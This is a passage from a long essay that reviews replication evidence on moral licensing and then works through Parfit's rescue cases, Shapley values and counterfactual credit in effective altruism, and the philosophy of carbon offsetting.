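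Kuper and Bott tried to estimate how large the effect would be without publication bias. They first cleaned the 2017 data, which listed one study's effect of about 0.5 twice, as 3.2 and 3.5. They then applied two corrections. The first checks whether smaller, less precise experiments report larger effects, as they will if only those that happened to find large effects are published. It then extends that trend to a perfectly precise experiment, which gave an effect of −0.05. The second estimates how much less often nonsignificant results are published and adjusts the average to account for the missing ones. It gave 0.18, or about 55 percent.

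Both corrections have weaknesses. The trend method sometimes corrects too much, and its margin of error here ran from −0.26 to 0.16. The other method depends on which results one assumes journals favor. When Kuper and Bott assumed that journals also favored results that just missed significance, its estimate fell to about 0.05 or less. They concluded that the average effect is very small but could not say that it is zero.

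An earlier case gives reason to take such corrections seriously. A meta-analysis of almost 200 experiments found an average effect of 0.62, supporting the theory that willpower runs out with use. The trend method suggested that there was no effect, and two large replication projects then found none.

### Repeating the experiments

Any statistical correction relies on a guess about what the missing studies found. Repeating the experiments with more people and a plan fixed in advance avoids this. Kuper and Bott report that a collaboration of many laboratories repeated the experiment on sexist statements with 3,134 people and found a licensing effect of 0.15, compared with the original effect of 0.87 among men.

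Other well-known results did not replicate. In a 2009 experiment, people who wrote a story about themselves using flattering words gave less to charity afterwards. In a 2010 experiment, people who had bought environmentally friendly products cheated and stole more. Larger repeats, with 801 and 1,274 people, found neither effect. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, point out that another team also used the story-writing task in 2009 and found that it made people more helpful, which is a consistency effect rather than licensing.

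Xiao and colleagues repeated the hiring experiment as a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data, so the result could not affect the decision to publish. They analyzed answers from 932 American adults recruited online. In the police scenario, credentials made almost no difference, with an effect between 0.02 and 0.08 depending on which participants they included. In the cement scenario, the effect was reversed, between −0.38 and −0.50. People whose best applicant had been a woman were less inclined than others to say that the next job suited a man.

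People without credentials in the new experiment favored men and white people more than Monin and Miller's students had in 2001. This is evidence against the explanation that Americans have become less prejudiced since then and have no prejudice left for credentials to release. One of the study's reviewers suggested instead that the students in 2001 may have felt they were choosing the best applicant despite her sex, while some people now may feel they are choosing her because of it, and react by insisting that sex should not matter in hiring. Xiao and colleagues had no data to test this idea. If it is right, whether a choice works as a credential depends partly on the politics of the time.

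At the end of the experiment, Xiao and colleagues also asked participants what they thought of the choices. Participants saw hiring the Black or female star as a sign of less prejudice, and preferring a man or a white person for the later job as a sign of more. The theory of credentials depends on both beliefs, but although participants held them, their conduct did not change as the theory predicts. Perhaps people rarely think about what a choice implies about them until somebody asks.

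A failed replication may reveal a problem with one procedure rather than with licensing in general. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, therefore sampled the literature at random. They listed about 110 experiments suitable for running online, and 22 doctoral students repeated one each, with two and a half times as many participants as the original. Licensing appeared in 73 percent of the original findings but in only two of the 25 new ones, one of them borderline. Five of the new findings showed consistency, and the other 18 showed no clear effect. These results come from slides that give few details of the individual studies.

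They also calculated that a typical original study had only a 59 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it reported. Yet 73 percent of the studies succeeded, more than would be expected, which again suggests that failed studies are missing from the record.

Ferguson and colleagues widened the search to include experiments not designed to test for licensing. Across 217 results from 31,242 people, the average effect was close to zero, at 0.04. People who had done a good deed did more bad things afterward, such as cheating, with an effect of 0.25, but that figure fell to about zero under the same kinds of correction that Kuper and Bott had used. An earlier good deed usually made no difference to later good acts, such as giving to charity.

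The exception was "foot-in-the-door" experiments, in which a researcher asks for a small favor and then a larger one. People who agreed to the first were considerably more likely to agree to the second, with an effect of −0.44 across 37 results. In one 1979 experiment, people who agreed to help promote a blood drive were then more likely to sign up to give blood.

Ferguson and colleagues used the same data to test two theories of licensing, credentials and credits, and found little support for either. If credentials work by making a doubtful act look innocent, licensing should appear when the later act is ambiguous and belongs to the same area of life as the good deed. In such experiments they found either no effect or a slight tendency to act consistently with the good deed, depending on how they judged ambiguity. If credits work, licensing should appear wherever people run little risk of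 looking like hypocrites, but the average effect there was also about zero. They thought it worth testing another theory, that people remember their good deeds when a reward tempts them. This could explain why licensing appeared only for bad acts, if it appeared at all, since cheating brings a gain while skipping a donation only avoids a cost.

### Whether anyone is watching

A good deed could license worse conduct by improving a person's opinion of himself or other people's opinion of him. Licensing should fade when nobody is watching if it depends on reputation, but not if it depends on self-image. Rotella and colleagues argue that so many replications failed because psychologists had moved their experiments from laboratories, where participants could be watched, to the internet, where they could not.

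Monin and Miller had tried early on to separate these explanations. Some students picked a Black star applicant for one experimenter, then received the police scenario from another who seemed unaware of that choice. These students favored a white officer about as much (4.8) as students who made the same choice but dealt with one experimenter throughout (4.9), and more than students without credentials (4.2). Monin and Miller inferred that credentials work at least partly through self-image, but the study had only 30 students, about ten per group.

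Rotella and colleagues had far more data, from 115 experiments with 21,770 people, and registered their predictions in advance. Two coders rated how visible the participants' actions were to other people. Participants who answered alone or online counted as unobserved, those in a shared laboratory or classroom as partly observed, and those who gave their answers directly to an experimenter as observed. The coders had enough information to rate 119 results.

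| Observation | Results | People | Average effect | Effect corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Partial or unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Direct | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The corrected figures combine 36 statistical models that make different assumptions about publication bias. For people under direct observation, the data were about nine times more likely if licensing exists than if it does not, whereas for unobserved people they were about nine times more likely if it does not exist. An effect of 0.51 means that if we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had done good would behave worse about 64 percent of the time.

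If licensing depended only on what people think of themselves, the presence of an observer should make little difference. Rotella and colleagues suggest that earning a good reputation takes more effort than keeping one. Someone who has just been generous in front of an experimenter can, without consciously planning it, be a little less generous a few minutes later and still seem decent. Their theory covers only small lapses, and they do not expect people to steal a car after giving to charity.

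The evidence that reputation plays a role depends heavily on 11 results from experiments in which participants were observed. These experiments averaged about 50 people, and small experiments are the most vulnerable to publication bias. Corrected for this bias, the effect could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.79. When Rotella and colleagues reran their analysis with different starting assumptions, the estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, and the evidence favored licensing in five of the six reruns.

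The comparison is also a correlation. Nobody assigned people at random to be watched, and most of the original researchers did not design their experiments to study observation, so the experiments with an observer may have differed in another way that produced the effect. Some of the figures also fit the self-image explanation. Among unobserved people, those who took part in person still showed licensing, at 0.25 before any correction, while those online did not. Rotella and colleagues think that being in a laboratory makes people feel watched even when they are alone. This is plausible, but it makes the reputation theory harder to refute. They call the evidence on self-image inconclusive.

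Xiao and colleagues looked for signs that reputation mattered in their experiment by asking participants how much they cared about it. Credentials had no more effect on participants who cared a great deal than on those who did not. However, everyone took part online, where even people who care about their reputation have little reason to hold back.

If licensing does depend on being seen, it could explain why a well-known campaigner grows careless or rude in front of colleagues who admire her, but not why Marta hid the state of the brakes. Someone who conceals a wrong is not relying on her good name to make it look innocent, though Marta's good name may still have stopped others from checking.

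### Good deeds still to come

People who work for a distant goal rely on good that has not happened yet, so the most relevant kind of licensing for them is prospective licensing, in which planning a good deed leads to worse conduct. The evidence for it is thin. In a study by Cascio and Plant, students expressed more prejudice after saying they would give blood. In other studies in the same paper, people who expected to join a fundraiser later made racially biased choices. Donnelly and colleagues mention a 2014 experiment in which people who expected to give to charity cheated more.

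Rotella and colleagues found only five results on intended good deeds, from 553 people. The average effect was 0.53, higher than for good deeds that people had done, remembered or imagined. But the margin of error ran from 0.13 to 0.92, and the average is not corrected for publication bias. Such corrections have removed most of the effect elsewhere and might well do the same here.

Some foot-in-the-door experiments also begin with a promise but had the opposite result. People who agreed to promote a blood drive became more willing to give blood. The results may differ because of what the researchers asked for next. Refusing to give blood after promising to promote the blood drive would look inconsistent, but a student can express prejudice and still keep a promise to give blood. Perhaps a movement should worry more that its members will behave badly in matters the cause does not cover than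 that they will abandon the cause.

People may also do good because they are planning something bad. Merritt, Effron and colleagues (2012), in *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials*, told some participants to expect a situation in which they might look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate. These participants then tried to show beforehand that they were not racist. So when someone with a good record does wrong, the record may not have caused the wrong, because he may have built it up expecting to need it.

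In six studies with 3,607 people, Helgason and Effron (2022) found that participants judged a falsehood less harshly when they imagined that it might come true. A campaigner who tells donors that most of parliament supports her bill, when it does not yet, might benefit from this leniency. The studies suggest that people forgive a present wrong more easily when they can picture a future that would put it right. They are not evidence of prospective licensing, because they measured how people judge lies, and nobody in them earned credit by doing or planning a good deed.

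Some commentators see the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who planned to give his fortune away, as an example of prospective licensing. But his case, like Kopelev's, is a single life with no comparison group.

### Groups, petitions and years of activism

Members of a movement can take pride in what it has done even if they did little of it themselves. Xiao and colleagues mention evidence that the good deeds of a person's group can also license that person to behave worse. The psychologist Maryam Kouchaki tested this in four studies published in 2011. *Moral Credentialing by Association* (Bradley-Geist, King and colleagues, 2010) reports five studies on a similar question, whether people gain credentials from their relationships with members of racial minorities, particularly close relationships they have chosen.

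Licensing by other people's good deeds would be especially worrying in a large movement, because a single success could license thousands of members at once. The meta-analyses by Kuper and Bott, Rotella and colleagues, and Ferguson and colleagues provide little evidence on whether it is real, because they all excluded experiments on it. The original studies date from the same years as many experiments that later failed to replicate, so it would be unwise to put much weight on them until someone has repeated them on a larger scale.

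Licensing matters to campaigners because a supporter who signs a petition may feel that she has done her part. *Licence to Kill?* (Bryant and Hancox, 2022) studied whether signing a petition to reduce meat consumption makes people less willing to pledge to avoid meat themselves. People who signed were more likely to make the pledge. Part of the difference may be that people who sign such a petition are already more willing to give up meat. Making a pledge is also easier than avoiding meat for a year. Still, the result does not support the concern that signing makes people feel they have done enough.

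Licensing may depend on whether others see the first good deed. Ferguson and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which licensing occurred only if people performed both the first good deed and the later act in public. When the first deed was private, people became more helpful afterwards. This fits the idea that licensing depends on reputation, although other experiments on public and private deeds have found different patterns.

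None of these experiments followed people through years of activism. Ferguson and colleagues excluded every study in which the good deed and the later act were in separate sessions, because events in between could have affected the result. Nearly all the evidence in their analysis therefore concerns what people do within the same hour. Some researchers have asked people to report good and bad deeds as they go about their days and found signs of licensing, but such reports cannot rule out other causes as firmly as an experiment can.

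Some research gives reason to expect activists to be more consistent than people in a laboratory. According to *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), a review of the field, people tend to go on behaving well when they think about how their good deed relates to their values, while licensing is more likely when they think concretely about what they have done. Donnelly and colleagues list a 2012 experiment in which good deeds that cost something led to consistency and free ones led to licensing. Activists talk about values all the time, and their years of unpaid work are a large sacrifice. However, they also keep tallies of petitions signed and lives saved, which is the kind of concrete thinking associated with licensing. Ferguson and colleagues also found no reliable difference between experiments that drew attention to people's identity and those that drew attention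 to their deeds.

An average can also hide the rare, serious misconduct that matters most to a movement. If one person in fifty behaved much worse after a good deed and the other forty-nine behaved slightly better, the average effect could be zero. That one person could still do a charity great harm, for example as its treasurer. Most experiments are too small to detect such a rare reaction, and no ethics committee would approve a test of whether admired campaigners are more likely to put volunteers in danger.

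In most licensing experiments, the bad act does not help the good cause. Buying green products gives nobody a reason to steal, so if buyers steal more, the purchase must have changed how they feel about stealing. These experiments therefore do not test reasoning like Kopelev's, in which the wrong is a means to the goal.

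## Parfit's mine rescue and the division of credit for joint results

Members of large movements produce their results together. Kopelev was one of thousands of activists who searched for grain, and if Marta's law passes, she will share the credit with volunteers, doctors and members of parliament. Anyone who wants to weigh their part in a future good against a present wrong therefore has to know how large that part is. In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) showed that someone who decides what to do by the obvious method, dividing the result by the number of people who produced it, can let ten people die without saving anyone else.

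In Parfit's First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. Four people standing on a platform would be just heavy enough to raise the lift and save them all. Ruth, who stands in for Parfit's first-person narrator, could join three others on the platform, or she could go elsewhere and save ten other people by herself. If she leaves, a fifth rescuer will take her place.

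If Ruth is one of four rescuers at the mine, her equal share of the hundred lives saved is 25. If a fifth person joins them, Ruth's share is 20. Both shares are larger than the ten lives she could save elsewhere, so if she counts by shares, she should go to the mine. But the miners will live whether she goes or not, and the other ten will live only if she goes to them. If she does, 110 people survive instead of 100.

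Parfit tried to repair the method before giving it up. When Ruth joins four others on the platform, their shares fall from 25 lives each to 20. If she subtracts their combined loss of 20 from her own share of 20, she gets zero, which is correct. His Second Rescue Mission needs the opposite correction. Ruth is now one of only four rescuers, all hundred miners die if any of them stays away, and she could save fifty people elsewhere instead. If she counts only her share of 25, she will leave, and fifty fewer people will be saved. To get the right answer, she has to add the other three rescuers' shares, 75 lives in all, because they could save no one without her. This brings her total to 100.

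After both corrections, Ruth compares what happens if she goes with what happens if she doesn't, instead of dividing the credit. Parfit concluded that she should have made that comparison from the start.

### Three ways of counting

A person's counterfactual credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that person's contribution. When exactly four people are available, each has a counterfactual credit of 100 lives, so together they can claim 400 lives for a rescue that saved 100. The museum visitors who squeezed handgrips claimed more than 100 percent between them because they overlooked each other's work. The four rescuers' claims also exceed the total, even though the rescuers overlook nobody's work and each claim is true.

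If five people stand on the platform, each can say that the lift would have risen without him, so each has a counterfactual credit of zero, although together they saved a hundred miners. An equal split avoids both results. It credits each person with 25 lives when there are four rescuers and 20 when there are five, so the total is always 100.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, also adds up to the total. To calculate it, imagine that the participants arrive one at a time, and note how much the result improves as each one arrives. Then repeat this for every possible order of arrival and take the average:

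Shapley value of a person = (sum of what the person adds on arrival, over all orders) ÷ (number of orders)

With four rescuers, the first three to arrive add nothing and the fourth adds 100 lives. The four can arrive in 24 different orders, and Ruth comes fourth in six of them, so her value is 6 × 100 ÷ 24 = 25. With five rescuers, the fourth to arrive still adds 100 and the fifth adds nothing. Ruth comes fourth in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so her value is 24 × 100 ÷ 120 = 20.

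These figures match the equal split because the rescuers are interchangeable. The methods give different results when people contribute different amounts. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere 2020) reprints a puzzle by Ozzie Gooen in which Emma sees fifty puppies drowning in a pond. She can save thirty alone, but she calls over a stranger, Phil, and together they save all fifty. If Emma comes first in the order, she adds 30 and Phil adds 20. If Phil comes first, he adds nothing, because he would not have noticed the puppies, and Emma then adds 50. Their Shapley values are the averages, 40 for Emma and 10 for Phil. An equal split would give them 25 each. Their counterfactual credits are 50 and 20, which add up to 70.

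### What the figures are for

Counterfactual credit helps a person choose between acts, while shares help people divide something afterwards, such as prize money, praise or a bill. If the mine's owner offers the four rescuers a reward of $100,000, settling their claims by counterfactual credit would require him to pay the full amount four times. If Ruth is still deciding where to go, the size of her share of the reward should not affect her decision.

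People who confuse deciding what to do with assigning credit argue past each other. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) defends the philosopher William MacAskill against another philosopher, Leif Wenar. MacAskill had written that donors who pay for bed nets save lives from malaria. Wenar asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy when other people invented the nets and the boy's mother chose to trust the aid workers. According to the post, Wenar made the mistake that Parfit exposed in 1984. A reader commented that Wenar was discussing who deserves credit, while Parfit was discussing what to do. The reader seems to be right, because a donor can be correct that the boy would have died without her money and still be wrong to claim all the credit for saving him.

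The post has a better argument against using shares of credit to make decisions. If we used shares, paying $100 to a person who delivers a life-saving medicine would count for half as much as paying $100 to a robot that delivers it, because people take a share of the credit and robots don't. Yet the patient survives either way. Shares depend on whom we decide to count, which is tolerable when assigning praise but not when choosing whom to save.

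Neither kind of figure justifies Ruth in harming someone. Once the rescue is over, her counterfactual credit for it has no bearing on her next choice, just as Marta's ten years of service had none on hers. Her Shapley value of 25 is a claim against the other rescuers about how to divide what they achieved. A cyclist she runs over on the way home was not a party to that division, so he owes her nothing under it.

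### Double counting in effective altruism

Charities in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, routinely make these calculations because their donors want to know what their money achieved. Joey Savoie (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, warned that these charities were counting the same good several times. He compared them with the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate groups estimated the deaths from separate diseases. A staff member added up the figures for the four biggest killers in one poor country and got more deaths than the country had from all causes.

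In Savoie's example, a donor gives $1,000 after four organizations have each spent $500 on finding, persuading or advising her. Each organization reports that it raised two dollars for every dollar it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, posted on the movement's online forum a day later, defends the individual figures. If the donor would have given nothing had any one of the organizations been missing, each has a counterfactual credit of $1,000, and the mistake is to add the credits together. We calculate each credit by supposing that one organization was missing and the other three were there. To find out what all four achieved together, we have to suppose that all of them were missing. The donor would then have given nothing, so together they raised $1,000.

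This is correct, but a donor who reads four separate annual reports may never ask that last question. A comment under Savoie's post shows why she should. Suppose one group spends $6 on research, another spends $6 on publicizing it, and together they raise $10, which neither could have raised alone. If the research will happen anyway, giving $6 to the publicity is a good use of money. If the researchers will only do the work because they expect the publicity, the donor is helping to spend $12 to raise $10. She needs to know whether the researchers would do the work without the publicity, and she can't learn that from a formula for dividing credit.

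Other commenters doubted that the problem was common. One from 80,000 Hours, a group that gives career advice, wrote that the group rarely claimed more than 30 percent of a result. It usually assumed that the people it advised would have changed careers anyway, six months to four years later. Another commenter had asked campaign groups how much credit they deserved for a new policy and received answers like "40%", which he found meaningless. He found it more useful to ask when the policy would have come in without them.

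Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argued that the movement should use Shapley values instead of counterfactual credit, partly because counterfactual credit can lead people to choose badly as a group. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that would produce 15 units of good, or each fund a $1,000 project that would produce 10. If both give to the large project, each gets counterfactual credit for all 15 units, compared with 10 for a small one. Two donors who each maximize their counterfactual credit will therefore produce 15 units together instead of 20. Their Shapley values for the large project are only 7.5 each, so donors who use Shapley values will correctly choose the small ones.

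Defenders of counterfactual credit reply that Alice could talk to Bob and agree that they will each fund a small project. The philosopher Toby Ord made a more serious objection, which Sempere quotes in his second post. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the large project, Alice's money will produce 15 units there and 10 elsewhere. If she decides by Shapley value, she will still give elsewhere, and the world will be worse off. Ord suggested using Shapley values only among people who have not yet made up their minds, and treating everyone else's choices as fixed. Sempere answered that donors who follow this advice are easy to exploit, because anybody can get their money for a favorite project by committing to it first.

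Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, agreed with Sempere, using the Covid vaccines as an example. Regulators approved three Western vaccines at around the same time, so counterfactual credit makes each look almost worthless because the other two would have existed without it. A commenter replied that nobody knew in advance that all three would succeed, and each team might have been the only one. He also gave an example in which Shapley values mislead. Three teams each have an even chance of making a vaccine worth 8 units, and trying costs each team 2 units. The expected gain is 2 units whether one team tries or two do. With three teams, the chance of at least one success rises to 87.5 percent, but the expected gain falls to 1 because the third team costs more than it adds. Each team's Shapley value is still a third of a unit, so if teams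 go ahead whenever their value is positive, all three will try. Another commenter answered that a positive value only shows that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that a team should compare taking part with its other options.

Ord's compromise seems about right. Once other people's choices are settled, a person who wants to do good should ask what difference she would make. If those choices are still open, the participants need a joint plan, and Shapley values are at best a rough substitute for talking to each other. The debate concerns where to send money and effort, and both sides measure harm and good by the same method.

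### Two methods for one act

People also often use counterfactual reasoning to defend doing harm. According to the replaceability argument, if I refused, someone else would do the same thing with the same result, so my doing it makes no difference and I have done no harm. Soldiers, arms dealers and employees of AI companies have all used this argument.

The argument applies equally to good deeds. In one of Parfit's examples, you can save either J's life, which somebody else will certainly save if you don't, or K's arm, which nobody else can save. You should save the arm, because saving J's life would make no difference to J. Sempere describes a charity that has a useful post to fill and several equally qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. The applicant who is hired gets no counterfactual credit for the work, however much good it does. If there are three applicants and the post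 produces 100 units of good, the Shapley value gives the charity 75 and each applicant about 8, including the two who aren't hired.

A person can claim too much credit by applying the argument that someone would have replaced him only to the harm. Suppose a city needs four operators to run its flood pumps for a night. The pumps will keep water out of 100 houses and send it into 60 others downstream, whose owners nobody has asked. Owen is one of the four. When a reporter asks about the houses that stayed dry, he says the pumps would have stopped without him, so he saved all 100. When she asks about the houses downstream, he says the city had a fifth operator on call, so they would have flooded anyway. He credits himself with saving 100 houses and flooding none, although the fifth operator would also have kept the 100 dry.

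Both answers are about the same night, and there either was a fifth operator or there wasn't. If Owen uses one method and one set of facts for both, his surplus disappears:

| How Owen counts | Houses saved | Houses flooded | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual credit, nobody on call | 100 | 60 | +40 |
| Counterfactual credit, equally good fifth operator on call | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, four operators | 25 | 15 | +10 |
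| Shapley value, five operators | 20 | 12 | +8 |
| "Without me" for the good, "someone else" for the harm | 100 | 0 | +100 |

The balances in the first four rows differ because the methods have different purposes, but they all reflect both the houses the pumps saved and the houses they flooded. The last row, which uses Owen's own method, leaves out the flooded houses. If the pumps had flooded 150 houses, the night's work would have done more harm than good. Counterfactual credit would then give Owen a balance of −50 or zero, and the Shapley value would give him −12.5 or −10, but his own method would still give him +100.

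Sometimes a person does make a difference to the good and none to the harm. If the fifth operator were clumsier than Owen, and would have saved only 90 houses while flooding the same 60, Owen could truthfully say he had saved ten houses and flooded none, because both figures would come from comparing the same two nights. But his credit would be ten houses, a tenth of what he claimed, and it would depend on his being better than his substitute, which few people can judge well.

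Counterfactual credit can also add up to more than the good done when each person's credit is calculated separately. In another case from Sempere's second post, one person kills a man and another brings him back to life. The killer's counterfactual harm is zero, because the man ends up alive either way, while the rescuer is credited with one life. Gooen pointed out that the pair could do this a hundred times and ask for credit each time. Under the Shapley value, the killer gets minus half a life and the rescuer plus half, so their combined credit is zero. A movement in which some members repair damage that others have caused could accumulate counterfactual credit in the same way, even if everyone described their own actions truthfully.

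### Asking what people do together

If Owen applies the replaceability argument to both the good and the harm, he gets neither credit nor blame. This is hard to accept when there is only harm. Parfit imagined two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. By counterfactual reasoning, neither gunman harmed him, since he would have died from the other bullet. Sempere gives the example of ten people who each publish a copy of GPT-2, an early AI language model, where the first copy released does all the damage. Each can say that the other nine would have done it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage.

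Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He did not want to divide the harm into shares. He accepted that neither gunman, taken alone, harms the man, but held that both act wrongly because together they kill him. He applied the same idea to a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. The victims end up in agony. Each torturer should ask whether his act is one of a set that together causes great suffering, and it plainly is.

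The remedy works only if we can tell who belongs to the group. Parfit proposed counting only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The man would have lived if both gunmen had held their fire. He would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but that group is larger than necessary, so Astaire is innocent.

Parfit admitted that this definition fails when five people stand on a platform that needs only four. Any two of them could have prevented the rescue by staying away, so there are ten smallest groups and no way to choose between them. People who say they are replaceable are often in this position. If a fifth operator had been on call, it would have taken refusals from two operators, but any two, to stop Owen's pumps.

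To deal with such cases, Parfit turned to what people believe when they act. A group is too large if at least one member could have stayed away without reducing the benefit. Someone who believes that a group is too large, or would be if he joined, has no moral reason to join it. This explains why nobody needs to be the fifth person on the platform.

The same test causes trouble when applied to harm. Either of the two gunmen could have held his fire without saving the man, so their group also has an unnecessary member. If being unnecessary removes the reason to join a rescue, it is unclear why it doesn't also remove the reason to stay out of a killing. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argued that Parfit's discussion is inconsistent about whether taking part matters when one's own part makes no difference.

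Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, replied that Parfit's argument does not depend on mere participation. Each gunman belongs to the set because his bullet entered the man's body, which causally connects his act to the death even though it did not change whether the man died. This distinguishes him from a bystander who cheered, but not from the fifth rescuer, whose weight also helped push the platform down.

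To separate those two, we probably have to say that the duty not to take part in harming people is stricter than the duty to take part in helping them. Most people believe this, although a consequentialist would need to derive it from results. If the duties differ in this way, Owen gets no credit for the houses that stayed dry, because a substitute was on call, but he is still accountable to the owners downstream.

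## Carbon offsets and whether good can cancel harm

Owen's pumps saved some houses and flooded others on the same night. More often, people do harm in one place and then try to cancel it by doing good somewhere else, which philosophers call moral offsetting. Carbon offsets are the most familiar example. Many people think it is fine to fly if the traveler pays to remove the carbon dioxide the flight emits, though they would never excuse a crime because the criminal gave to charity.

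In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson describe Nikita, who wants to fly from London to Thailand for a holiday. She worries about the emissions, so she pays an organization to plant enough trees to capture at least as much gas as her flights emit. At the paper's rate of one tonne of carbon dioxide per 3,077 kilometers, the round trip emits about six tonnes, and a trip to New York later in the year would bring her total to about ten. They cite an estimate of 0.000226 deaths per tonne, or about one death for every 440 travelers who emit ten tonnes each.

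### Broome's argument that an offset prevents harm

The philosopher John Broome defended buying carbon offsets in his book *Climate Matters* (2012). He began his lecture *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change* (Broome 2012) by separating two kinds of duty. The duty of goodness is to make the world better, and we owe it to nobody in particular. We owe duties of justice to particular people, who have a right to what we owe them. The duty not to harm others is a duty of justice.

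Broome argued that emissions breach this duty. By his rough estimate, a person from a rich country emits about 800 tonnes in her lifetime and shortens other people's lives by some months in total. She does this knowingly and mostly for her own benefit. Her victims are mostly poorer people and future generations, who do her little harm in return. Broome concluded that her carbon footprint should be zero unless she makes restitution.

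Nikita can hardly make restitution, because her victims are scattered around the world and across centuries, and nobody knows how much she owes them. If a lifetime's emissions shorten other people's lives by a total of six months, her ten tonnes shorten them by about two days. The estimate that John and colleagues cite implies about five weeks.

Nikita can measure gas much more reliably than harm. If she removes a tonne from the air for every tonne she emits, she adds nothing overall, so in Broome's view she does no harm through the climate. He therefore denied that offsetting is a kind of compensation. Offsetting is more like dropping a brick over someone's foot and catching it before it lands, an example from John and colleagues.

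If Broome is right, Nikita earns no moral credit from her offset, which only returns her to the moral position she would have been in if she had stayed at home. Broome also did not recommend offsets as a way of doing good. He estimated that a few hundred dollars a year spent on them extends other people's lives by a day or two, while the same money could cure someone of tuberculosis and give that person many more years. Nikita should still buy the offsets, because she owes it to the people she would otherwise harm.

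Foerster's *Moral Offsetting* counts a good deed as a moral offset only if the bad deed still does harm when a person does both. On Broome's account, Nikita's flight and her trees together do no harm, so they don't meet this definition. A working carbon offset is therefore a poor precedent for people who leave a harm in place and do good elsewhere.

The philosopher Dan Baras rejects the view that flying and offsetting is as good as not flying. In *Carbon Offsetting* (2022), he points out that on this view an average American could pay $210 and go on emitting more than 14 tonnes a year without guilt.

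### Whether the offset protects the same people

The atmosphere is chaotic, as Broome himself stressed in a later article, so a small change in one place can alter the weather everywhere within weeks. John and colleagues use this against him. Nikita emits gas over an ocean in May, and her new trees in the Congo Basin absorb gas in June. Decades later, storms strike at different times and places than if she had done neither. Some people die who would have lived, and her trees do not help them. John and colleagues compare her to Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety in poor countries, preventing at least as many deaths.

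In "Offsetting and Risk Imposition" (2021), Barry and Cullity asked when reducing a risk can make it permissible to impose one. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson objected that offsets help different people from those the emissions harm. Barry and Cullity replied, in "Do We Impose Undue Risk When We Emit and Offset?", that changing who suffers a harm is different from making anyone more likely to suffer it. Suppose officials are about to draw one of a hundred numbered balls from a bag to decide who will suffer some harm, and you shake the bag. You will almost certainly change who is harmed, but everybody still has a one in a hundred chance of being harmed.

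Barry and Cullity also imagine two people whose motorboats leak poison into a river above a town. Meg runs a machine that removes the same amount of poison from the same river, so the people downstream are as safe as if she had stayed at home. Greg runs his machine in a different river. He makes one town safer and another more dangerous, and he can't justify the danger to the second town by pointing to the first. Barry and Cullity think Nikita is like Meg, because when Nikita buys her offset, nobody can identify a group whose prospects she has made worse.

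Trees planted to offset a flight take time to grow, so people alive soon after it may face a little more risk. Barry and Cullity calculate that if the removal lags a year behind the emissions, a lifetime of emitting and offsetting takes about four hours of life from other people, compared with six months without offsetting. They think convenience or enjoyment can justify a loss this small. Elson (*Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, 2024) also defends offsets, arguing that shifting harms need not be unjust. Mintz-Woo (*Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, 2024) replies that the delay can increase risks, and that even without a delay we could defend not emitting as the default.

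John and colleagues test the appeal to risk with the example of a mercenary, Carolina, who fires into the air so that her bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians. She then regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Each person's risk of death from all the shooting is now no higher than before she fired, but she has still acted wrongly.

The example is less decisive than it looks, because Carolina was trying to kill people. Suppose a quarry owner's blasting slightly raises every villager's risk of being hit by a stone. He then secures a loose cliff above the village, which lowers everyone's risk by the same amount. Many people would accept that, although the family of a villager killed by a stone from the quarry might not. Barry and Cullity have the better argument about risk, but they concede that conduct that adds no risk may still be wrong for other reasons.

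Barry and Cullity defend only offsets that remove greenhouse gas from the atmosphere. Most of the projects Broome recommended, such as wind farms and efficient cooking stoves, instead prevent other people from emitting it. Barry and Cullity compare this to paying a neighbor to cancel a boat trip that would put poison in the river, then taking your own. You have still added poison, and they don't think you can take credit for the poison your neighbor would have added.

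Berkey, in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, thinks Barry and Cullity's rule is too strict. In his example, a river holds 1,000 units of poison and each boat trip adds 100. If you and Ned both go boating and you spend $100 on removing 100 units, the river ends up with 1,100. If you go but pay Ned $50 to stay at home, and spend the other $50 on removing 50 units, it ends up with 1,050. The town would prefer the second option, but the rule forbids it. Berkey would have you spend at least as much as full removal would cost, in whatever way protects the town best. This is more plausible but could be expensive for Nikita, since offsets are cheap partly because most people who should buy them don't.

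### Saving two people and killing one

If paying to remove a tonne of gas makes it permissible to emit one, could saving two strangers make it permissible to kill someone? The psychiatrist Scott Alexander raised a similar question in *Ethics Offsets*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He took an estimate that donating $3,340 to global health charities saves a life, and multiplied it by a hundred to be safe. He imagined a dying millionaire who gives away $334,000 and murders a man he dislikes. Nobody will catch him, and the victim has no family or friends. Alexander plainly felt that something was wrong but struggled to say what. His best answer was that less careful people might follow the example, but he suspected that the millionaire could pay to offset that too.

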